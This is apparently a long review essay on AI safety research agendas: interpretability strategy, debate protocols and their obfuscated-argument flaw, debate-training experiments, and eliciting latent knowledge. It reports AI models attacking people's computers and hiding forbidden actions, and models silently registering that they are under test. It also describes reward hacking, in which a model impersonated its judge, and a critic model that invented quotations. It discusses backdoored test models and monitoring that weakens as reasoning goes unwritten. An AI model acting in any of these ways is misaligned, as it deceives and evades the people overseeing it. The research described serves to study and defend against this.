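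Nanda and colleagues partly agreed with the critics. They wanted some of the field to do curiosity-driven research, though they disagreed among themselves about how much. They also thought researchers already did too much of it because it is enjoyable. They acknowledged that, in a strictly technical sense, they were giving up on complete reverse engineering.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself and not for his team. He compared most current methods to debugging a program by printing out a few of its values. Each experiment provides a little information, and the resulting picture can be badly wrong. A proper debugger lets the programmer watch the program run and discover several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao thought full understanding would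 be most valuable where two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as when one explanation is that the model is scheming.

Gao also argued that advanced AI will probably look very different from today's models. Developers who know why a safety method works have some idea of when it will stop working, but a method that works for unknown reasons might fail at any time. He thought everyone already knew that many pragmatic methods would break eventually.

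The technical part of his reply relied on sparse circuits. In 2022 researchers had explained how a small language model completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to" with "Anna", a task they called indirect object identification. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels, and it did not try to explain the neurons in the layers between the heads.

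Gao's team instead trains models from scratch under a constraint that leaves few connections between their parts. The team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity in these models with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

Gao's team also used a somewhat stricter test of whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour. Researchers test this by switching off everything outside the circuit, replacing each part's activity with an average. The 2022 work averaged over similar sentences, so the supposedly disabled parts could still carry the information that the text was about two people and that a name should come next. Gao's team averaged over all kinds of text, which removes that information, so the circuit has to do more of the computation itself.

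A model trained to have few connections can be expected to have simple circuits, and Gao conceded that this makes the comparison with 2022 harder. Even in these models, a neuron picked at random is much harder to understand than those in the circuits he described. He accepted that the method cannot scale to the largest models by itself, but guessed that his team could extend its methods to existing models. He hoped to build a fully understandable version of GPT-1, the first language model in OpenAI's GPT series, and to use what researchers learned from it to build an understandable GPT-2.

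Gao had a strong answer to the complaint from Nanda's team that ambitious work lacked good feedback. Researchers can write down an explanation of each feature, predict the feature's activity from the explanation alone, and put the predicted activity back into the model. If the explanation is right, the model should work as well as before. This test is harder to satisfy than a reconstruction score because it checks the explanation as well as the features. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress with somewhat weaker ones.

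The autoencoder results are still a warning that a team can spend years improving a demanding score without finding out whether success would help anyone. Nanda and colleagues want ambitious work to be tested on practical tasks, like everything else. But if full understanding is useful mainly for future systems that hide their intentions, a task on today's models may not show its value, especially if a probe trained on labelled examples can already do that task.

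### Can a person understand a whole network?

A commenter replied to Gao by asking what "full understanding" would mean. The commenter first considered defining it as a person being able to answer any question about the model. This seemed impossible, because a capable AI absorbs more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind.

Perhaps the person could instead look up the relevant detail for each question, but being certain of an answer such as "the model is not lying here" would still require knowing about the whole network, to rule out a hidden mechanism elsewhere that changes the result. The commenter considered a third version, in which good but imperfect arguments make the answer much more reliable than pragmatic methods could. Experience had made the commenter less hopeful about this too. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment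 understates what the disabled part was doing. The commenter also questioned whether a goal reduced this far should still be called ambitious.

The objection works well against the idea that one person could understand everything, but it is less decisive against looking up details as needed. Engineers can be confident about one part of a large program without reading the rest, provided the program limits how the parts can affect one another. Ordinary neural networks have few such limits, which is why the objection applies to them. Gao's sparse models are partly an attempt to create these limits. Paul Christiano's bet on formal explanations avoids the problem differently because it doesn't require a person to understand the explanation.

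Despite these doubts, the commenter liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted people to continue them, partly because their results seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems. Another commenter argued for doing both ambitious and pragmatic work. If developers train a model against a warning sign that interpretability researchers have found, the model may learn to hide the sign instead of dropping the behaviour, which limits what pragmatic methods can achieve. A deeper understanding might show where the behaviour comes from and let developers correct it there. The commenter thought there might be time for this, especially if AI systems could do much of the work.

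The two camps' views were closer than the titles of their pieces suggest. Nanda's team called complete reverse engineering one bet among several, and both Nanda and Lindsey commented on a draft of Gao's essay. The camps disagreed mainly about what an additional researcher should work on and whether tests of understanding count as progress before anyone has found a use for the result.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

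A year later Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had focused on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into parts, but over the previous year had moved substantially towards work that might improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had also begun to study models' thinking at different levels of abstraction, rather than always starting from the smallest parts.

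The team had more to investigate because Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic needed to find out why and explain it publicly. This was natural work for interpretability researchers, since whether a model misunderstood its instructions or knowingly ignored them depends on what was going on inside it.

Models had also become better at thinking without writing their thoughts down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The DeepMind team's success with the shutdown puzzle had depended on the model explaining its confusion in plain English. If later models do this less, researchers will have to look inside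 them more often, though they may not need to understand them completely. Lindsey also wanted to know why alignment training sometimes changes a model's behaviour only in narrow situations.

Some of the new tools produce output quite unlike a list of circuits. One, described by Anthropic, translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. The tool's training still rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations, the measure that had misled people about autoencoders. This time, however, the researchers also gave the tool to AI agents trying to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. The agents did better with it than with the alternatives.

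Older lines of work have continued on a smaller scale or for new purposes. Lindsey still lists basic science among the team's directions. In June 2026 the team published work by Anthropic fellows on a new kind of sparse autoencoder, and in October Anthropic described an improved way to read which concepts a model is using partway through its calculations. Chris Olah's position is less clear from this record. Shallow Review named him among the people pursuing reverse engineering, but it predates Lindsey's update, and that update describes the team's priorities rather than any one person's hopes.

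### Disappointment, new uses or lack of time

It matters why the teams changed course, because only some reasons count against the original goal. If the methods failed, people should be less confident that full understanding is possible. If more urgent work appeared, the goal may be as achievable as before but no longer the best thing for a particular team to work on. If time grew short, a good long-term project may have become too slow.

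Disappointment seems to have come first at DeepMind, where the team moved away from autoencoders straight after its predictions failed, nine months before it announced the broader change. The team also listed problems that a better autoencoder would not solve. Modern models reason at length, use tools and act over many steps, so explaining a single calculation covers less and less of what they do. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks contain some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that researchers have made progress only on the clear structure.

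The failure of one method can't by itself explain why the DeepMind team gave up the goal, since Gao saw the same results and kept it. The team also had to believe it had something better to do, and the behaviour of newer models gave it reason to. It now considers the promise of the new approach its strongest argument, ahead of disappointment with the old one.

Lindsey puts much more weight on urgent uses in explaining Anthropic's decision, so the decision should not count as a second, independent judgment that full reverse engineering had failed.

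Time pressure is the hardest factor to isolate. Nanda and colleagues took the possibility of human-level AI within 2–5 years seriously enough to especially value work that would pay off by then, but they said they would want quick feedback even if it were 20 years away. Lindsey's 6 to 18 months also suggests haste. But when Amodei argued in 2025 that interpretability had to succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful, he took the shortage of time as a reason to invest more in it. A deadline is a reason to abandon an ambitious project only if one doubts that the project can meet it, so the argument from time partly depends on disappointment. MIRI's leaders had reasoned similarly when they stopped funding agent foundations.

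A more cynical explanation is that AI companies want their researchers to be useful. Nanda and colleagues denied feeling such pressure from Google and pointed out that people outside the companies had argued for similar priorities, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, who had also questioned MIRI's plans in 2013. Their reply is fairly convincing about their own sincerity, but it does less to show that a company would have let them carry on indefinitely without useful results.

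Nanda's modest expectations for the ambitious programme probably made the change easier, since he could drop it without admitting he had been wrong about everything. Unlike many champions, his team also chose a test on which its favourite method should have done well, said so, and changed its plans when the method lost.

### Who still aims for full understanding

Shallow Review (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability, compared with 100 to 200 on reverse engineering, so most of the field had not followed DeepMind into pragmatic interpretability at that point. The categories overlap, and Lee Sharkey appears in both. The reverse engineering list also includes Gao, Lucius Bushnaq and David Bau.

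Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the original study of image networks and is now at the start-up Goodfire, now argues that he and most of the field misread the neurons that had convinced them of superposition, such as the one that responded to both cats and cars. Superposition was the main reason for building autoencoders. He thinks that ordinary design flaws in InceptionV1 overloaded its later layers, and that weak tools made those layers look even more confusing.

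He and his colleagues had been able to interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. When he added later improvements in network design, keeping the model's size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced these improvements to help deep networks learn, not to make them easier to interpret.

If Cammarata is right, the failure of autoencoders is little evidence against reverse engineering, because researchers were using a second network to untangle something that was not very tangled. Reverse engineering would then have been a better bet than its most prominent backers came to think, and they would have lost several years to autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) offers some support from language models. It reports that neurons in these models have effects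 in few places, that people can describe them briefly, and that the descriptions help predict when they will fire. One neuron, for example, responds mostly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes.

Cammarata's conclusion warrants caution. He calls his essay a working hypothesis, and he is a co-author of the five-author supporting paper, which also comes from Goodfire. The conclusion conflicts with Anthropic's blind comparison in 2023, in which the typical neuron of a small language model made no sense to the person scoring it. Different models and better tools might explain the conflict. Even with a complete set of accurate descriptions, researchers would still have to work out how millions of neurons act together, which is the problem Gao's critic raised.

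OpenAI has nevertheless held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

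## Debate: an agenda that survived a known flaw by changing its rules

Unlike interpretability researchers, who try to find out what is going on inside a model, debate researchers try to design training that rewards a model for telling the truth, whatever is going on inside it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, explained how this might work in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two years later Christiano helped expose a serious flaw in the idea, and its supporters have been changing the rules of debate ever since to get around it.

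### The 2018 game

In a debate, two copies of an AI each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Developers train the AI by having it play against itself many times, the method that produced superhuman Go programs. After training, they can ask it for an answer without holding a debate.

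Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with a choice of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of disagreement until they reach a statement the judge can assess, rather than listing every relevant factor, such as the beaches or the price. A debater who changes the subject loses.

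The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, because an equally able opponent will expose anything else. Irving and colleagues accepted that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

They also had a mathematical reason for hope. Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The class NP contains the questions for which a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. For example, an enormous sudoku may take ages to fill in, but a completed one is easy to check. A judge who checks a single AI's work can handle questions in NP. The class PSPACE, which researchers believe is much larger, contains every question a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

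Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. Let H be the judge's verdict on a question q after hearing the statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Alice can win if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge agrees with her:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

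Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". With only the first ∃, the formula describes NP. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, formulas like this describe all of PSPACE.

Counting prime numbers shows how debate works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. She must also say how many are below 500,000. If she gives the true figure, 41,538, her total implies 36,962 in the upper half, which is two too many, so Bob challenges that half. Alice must then split it the same way, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether it is prime and learns who was lying.

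But Bob has to know in every round which half contains the lie, so he must be able to count the primes himself. The theorem assumes he can, because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the comparison an analogy and did not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Six pixels of a digit

Language models were too weak for a proper debate in 2018, so the team used pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from six of its pixels chosen at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two programs that could see the whole picture debated which digit it was. One had to claim the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, three each. The judge chose whichever of the two digits looked more likely.

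With six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% alone and 85.2% with debate. The test was fairly demanding, because the team played each picture against all nine possible lies and credited the liar with a win if any of them worked.

The results depended heavily on the rules. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The game also favored honesty more than ordinary conversation does, because a debater could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel looked like.

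### The obfuscated argument

Beth Barnes and Christiano later tested debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. They found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to prevent them. For example, a dishonest debater could say something vague and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this, they let the opponent question a saved copy of that debater, which didn't know how the debate had continued and so couldn't adjust its story to fit. They then found a trick they could not prevent, which they called the obfuscated argument in *Debate update* (2020).

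Their simplest illustration involves RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. A computer can show quickly that such a number is not prime, but this test does not reveal the factors, and there is no known efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors. She picks some value X and argues as follows:

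- There is no prime factor below X.
- There is no prime factor above X.
- Therefore there are no prime factors at all.

The honest debater knows that one of the first two statements is false, but not which. If he challenges one of them, his opponent divides that range in two and makes the same argument again. With a small number such as 8,633, he could find the factor 89 and always choose the range that contained it, but with RSA-2048 he can only guess. His chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is about one in a thousand, and even then the remaining range would be far too large to search.

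The dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is either, so questioning her will not reveal it. And if the honest debater offers a long proof that the number does have factors, the dishonest debater can make the same complaint, that the proof contains a mistake somewhere but she can't find it.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and the judge has time to check 20 chosen at random. All 20 will be right if the argument is honest, but they will also be right 98% of the time if the argument has one false step. A judge who starts at even odds and finds no error should therefore become only about 50.5% confident that the argument is honest.

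Barnes and Christiano did not think the factoring example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. The physics arguments were more worrying because they had no similar weakness for the honest debater to point out. A debater builds such an argument by picking a statement that sounds relevant, would probably be true if her answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the statement is true and supports her answer, then defends the statement in the same way. After many repetitions, she is either defending something true or has assumed so many falsehoods that she can prove anything.

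This undermined the claim on which the agenda was built, because such a lie is easy to tell and may take more computation to refute than anyone has. Judges could refuse to believe any long argument that a single error would ruin, but they would then reject many true conclusions too. Barnes and Christiano wrote that their earlier hope had been "overly optimistic". They thought people could trust an argument only if it was small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. They also thought that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

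Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that Irving and others had raised the theoretical problem years earlier. Their new finding was that people could make such arguments in plain language, about ordinary questions, without cryptography.

### First repair: write out every step

By 2023 Irving was at Google DeepMind, where he co-wrote *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). The paper changed the rules of debate so that the honest side would never need unlimited computing power.

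In the simplest version, Alice writes out her whole chain of reasoning. Bob reads it and points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't use the factoring trick because she would never finish writing out a check of every range of possible factors. If her argument is short enough to write out, Bob has time to read all of it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this works for any computation of manageable length. If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest debater needs to do work roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

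Brown-Cohen and colleagues also dealt with questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because it is badly flawed. She must estimate what share of people would agree with her, say three quarters. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate. For this version, the researchers had to assume that small changes in people's answers would not greatly change the final conclusion. The number of judgements needed doesn't grow, but it can still be large. With the constants in the published proof, settling one disputed step could take about 20 million judgements, though theorists often choose generous constants to keep a proof simple.

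The repair's main assumption is that there is a complete argument that an AI could write out and people could check step by step. Debate was exciting in 2018 partly because it seemed to avoid this requirement. An AI might reach an answer quickly using concepts that people don't have, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people could check may then be far too long to produce. The repair therefore removes obfuscated arguments by giving up the long arguments in which they can occur.

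### Second repair: bet on where the error is

Prover-estimator debate brings the long arguments back. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer asked Bob to find the error. In this version:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
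3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim, until they reach a statement that a person can judge.

Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, especially if the error is large, and loses if she is wrong. The stakes rise each round, so if Bob lies early on, an honest Alice can more than recover her losses once Bob or, at the end, the human judge tells the truth.

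Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob says each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true but there is no chance that all ten are, so he rejects the conclusion. Alice now has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. If she picks a subclaim at random and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She would do better only if she knew where the error was, and then the argument would not be obfuscated.

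Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this generalises. Whatever dishonest strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low and needs only moderately more computation than hers. The extra computation is moderate only if Alice makes few subclaims at a time, because Bob's work grows with 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. They also proved that an honest Alice can always secure a positive reward if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable.

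An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the conclusion is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change that conclusion, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs ten steps to all be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.

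Stability matters because Bob can be dishonest too. He can respond to a true ten-step argument as he did to the false one, assigning each step a 90% probability and the conclusion 0%, and be only slightly wrong about each step. Because his answers are the same in both cases, the rules err on the side of caution and reject both arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the protocol needs stability to be useful, not to be safe. Without it, a liar still can't expect to win, but a truthful debater may not be able to either.

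An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the corrected paper dates from July 2026.

### Did the repairs solve the problem or move it?

In October 2026 the three who had found the error published a simpler protocol with Jonah Brown-Cohen, which also allows a much more precise answer to this question. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice again breaks up her claim, but now she says which subclaims are true. Bob may object that her argument is too fragile, and she loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks a subclaim at random, with carefully chosen weights, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

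Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support her claim, and that a majority is enough. If she is lying about the majority, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob then has about a one in four chance of finding one of those by picking at random, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If she had said that 50 of the 99 supported her, a single false example would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob would object because his chance of finding it might be only one in 50.

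If each of those papers depends on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more, the lowest level has 970,299 statements. As long as ρ is 4 at every level, Bob still catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. About 190 repetitions, each requiring one human judgement, would catch it 95% of the time. Honesty is now the best strategy for both players on every individual question, whereas the 2025 theorem guaranteed this only on average and with a weaker kind of equilibrium.

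Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can consult but not look inside. Any such protocol needs a number of judgements that grows like ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. In an argument where every step must be right, ρ equals the number of subclaims, so the judge may have to check nearly everything.

The repairs therefore solve half of the problem. Liars no longer profit from an error that nobody can find, which is an advance on 2020. The repairs don't show how to recognise a true argument that is both long and fragile. They assume stability instead, and the lower bound shows that this assumption is necessary unless someone finds a way round the black box. This limit is close to the one Barnes and Christiano described when they said that only small or robust arguments could be trusted. Theorists have made their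 worry exact and shown how efficiently a debate can work within that limit.

How much this matters depends on how often important truths have robust arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable to distrust any conclusion that depends delicately on many vague human judgements. That is convincing for medicine or social science, where several kinds of evidence usually point the same way. It is less convincing for contracts and software. In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had motivated their work with legal documents in which one misplaced comma had cost millions, and an argument that every clause of a contract is sound is about as fragile as an argument can be. (A computer can check a formal mathematical proof without any debate, so the loss is greatest where an argument is both fragile and informal.)

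Barnes admired the 2025 result but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are. She conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Nobody has yet measured how often debaters can do this.

Besides stability, the 2025 guarantee assumes that the AI can answer every subclaim. Barnes and Christiano had pointed out that experts are often justifiably confident for reasons they can't break into steps, such as a feel for a subject gained from long experience. Christiano's later work on eliciting latent knowledge is aimed partly at this kind of knowledge. A proof that honesty is the best strategy also doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Resolution, Irving's new organisation, calls debate useless if practical training cannot reach the safe equilibria.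 *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) likewise argues that the theory should centre on learning.

### Experiments with judges

While theorists changed the rules, other researchers tested whether debate helped judges at all. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise the earlier results as mixed. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues held one- or two-turn debates between people about long reading passages, and the judges became no more accurate. In 2023 Michael and colleagues let the debaters see a text that the judge could not. With skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4, debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong.

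In 2024 Khan and colleagues used the same hidden-text design with language models and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, especially when the researchers selected for persuasive debaters. Kenton and colleagues then removed the hidden text in many of their comparisons, so that the debaters' only advantage was being more capable. In those comparisons, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Hiding a text from the judge is a convenient way to imitate superior knowledge, but it lets debaters prove a point by quoting the text, and an AI with better judgement than its supervisor often won't have such an easy way to prove its point.

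Carro and colleagues tested people again, without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate them in three short turns each. They arranged for about half the judges to start with the wrong general belief about the subject. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

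The gain is statistically significant but not large, since guessing would be right half the time. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Accuracy on a related topic that was not debated rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance.

In 2018 Irving and colleagues worried that people would believe whatever they wanted to hear, and suggested using several judges. Carro and colleagues also tested this. When groups voted and more confident members' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study. This is encouraging because a dishonest debater would exploit a bias that most judges share.

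Debate did not reliably help AI judges, which would be much cheaper than human judges. It raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a decline that was not quite statistically significant. Using several AI judges did not significantly improve results. When copies of the same model discussed a question, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in groups of different models.

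### Training with debate

These experiments used debate to help a judge decide, but debate was originally meant for training AI. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used it that way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Developers increasingly train models on scores from another AI, and the model being trained tends to learn how to fool the AI judge instead of how to do the task, which is called reward hacking.

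The team trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the model played Alice, who solved a problem, and the judge decided whether her answer was right. In the debate version, the model also played Bob, who wrote a short criticism before the judge decided. Alice's reward was r, the share of the judge's votes that went to her, and Bob's was 1 − r. The model learned from both roles. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure what was happening.

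Without Bob, Alice soon learned to cheat. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. Her scores kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher with Bob (74.7%) than without him (72.6%). Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers.

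The steadiness matters more than the two points because developers can't tell when to stop training if nobody knows the right answers. They need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long.

Other findings count against the 2018 claim about lying. When Bob's criticisms had no length limit, he won almost every time because the judge found long criticisms persuasive, and the team had to limit him to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably produces debaters that fool the judge by default. The team had told Bob to admit when a solution was correct, but by late in training he rarely did. When they weakened the judge, he invented quotations and bluffed. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable, as debate's supporters would hope, though she too resorted to capital letters and accusations. In a separate test, Bob learned only slowly to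 convince the judge of the truth, even when the researchers rewarded him for doing so.

Other groups have also had mixed results. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues found in 2026 that debate training made a model better at mathematics, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. None of this work properly tests obfuscated arguments. A solution to a competition problem is short enough for the judge to read in full, so it can't conceal an error that neither debater can find.

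The DeepMind study was a research experiment that its authors call an early step, so it is not evidence that Google trains its released models this way. The closest thing to practical use is in mathematics. Li and colleagues cite large-scale training by Shao and colleagues in 2025, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. This is similar enough to debate to suggest that the basic idea is useful, but neither this training nor the DeepMind experiment used the rules that theorists designed to defeat obfuscation.

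### What Irving's persistence added

The two people who had reported the flaw later left debate for other work. Barnes was still working on debate at OpenAI in April 2021, when she explained it on the podcast AXRP. She then moved to model evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, and founded the organisation now called METR. Christiano turned to eliciting latent knowledge.

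Irving kept working on debate as he moved between employers. After OpenAI and DeepMind, he joined the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which listed him as chief scientist in October 2024. There he co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* with Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Benjamin Hilton. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, like those engineers write for nuclear plants.

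The sketch has two stages. If developers can make debate work, they can reward the right behaviour. If they also keep training the system while it is in use, they can correct its mistakes as they appear, so that it mostly behaves as they intend. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* limits the second stage to settings where no single mistake is disastrous, so that stage would not cover an AI that could do irreparable harm in one step. The missing pieces include an answer to obfuscated arguments, the weakness that had made others leave. The institute's alignment team, a government group, turned these pieces into a research agenda and could pay people to work on them.

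Irving probably made little difference to the experiments with judges. The 2018 paper had already made the idea public, and other people had their own reasons to test it. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, for example, Sam Bowman described human-judged debate between AIs as his group's main agenda and credited both the original paper and later work by Barnes and others.

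His persistence mattered more for the theory. He co-wrote both the 2023 and the 2025 repairs, when few others were working on the problem, and helped to bring in complexity theorists who had no earlier stake in debate. Some of them found the error in his theorem and, without him, produced a better protocol and proved its limits. Barnes and Christiano had helped by describing the flaw publicly and precisely, which gave newcomers a definite problem to solve. MIRI's secret programme gave outsiders no comparable problem to work on.

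Irving also seems to have stayed committed to debate without assuming it will work, since it is only one of Resolution's bets. That is sensible given the evidence so far. The theory has become much stronger since 2020, but the best training result came from a simple game of solution and criticism, constrained by a word limit. No published training experiment has used the repaired rules, so it is still unknown whether they would do better.

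## Eliciting latent knowledge: an agenda that few people fully understood

Debate can bring out only the reasons that an AI can put into words. Paul Christiano, who had helped invent debate, turned next to knowledge that a model uses but has no incentive to report. In 2021 he left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). That December he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published ARC's first technical report, on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

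### The diamond and the two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It controls the doors and alarms, and before it acts it predicts what the cameras will show. Its owners approve a plan if the predicted video looks right. But a thief could take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look right. An AI that predicts such scenes accurately has probably worked out that the diamond is gone, because it has to keep track of the photograph, but its owners can't learn this from the video.

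The obvious remedy is to train an extra piece of network, a reporter, to read the AI's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would supply the training answers for scenes they felt sure about. Unfortunately, two very different reporters would do well in this training: a direct translator, which reports what the AI believes, and a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe.

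The translator and the simulator agree on every scene that people judge correctly. They differ only where people would be fooled, and nobody can supply the right answers to train on in those cases, so more data of the same kind doesn't help and can even hurt. If people label 10,000 scenes and a trick fools them in 20, the translator matches 9,980 of the labels and the simulator matches all 10,000, so training would favour the simulator.

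### Builders, breakers and a contest

ARC's researchers treated the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a situation in which the proposal would produce the human simulator. The situation must be consistent with everything people know about machine learning, but the breaker does not have to show that it is likely.

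The builder might propose favouring the simplest reporter, arguing that a model of a human judge would be complicated. The breaker answers that the AI may think in concepts so foreign to people that translating them would be even more complicated. If the builder then favours the fastest reporter, because simulating a person takes a lot of computation, the breaker can answer that translating may take even more.

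This gave theorists a quick way to test ideas without waiting for a dangerous AI. It also suited Christiano's view that good results on weak models prove little. But a breaker can rule out methods that would have worked in practice, and experimenters have little to do. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) reports that ELK made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on current models.

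Early in 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals and received 197. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem, but outsiders could evidently read the report, understand the question and contribute an idea within weeks. That was much less true of ARC's next work.

Other groups ran experiments on easier versions of ELK. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked inside language models for a signal that behaves as truth should, giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. A human simulator's answers could be just as consistent, so this test alone can't identify the translator. Researchers at EleutherAI trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in a question, and could often recover the right answer from the models' activations. Redwood Research built test cases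 in which a model could fake its measurements.

### From a reporter to an explanation

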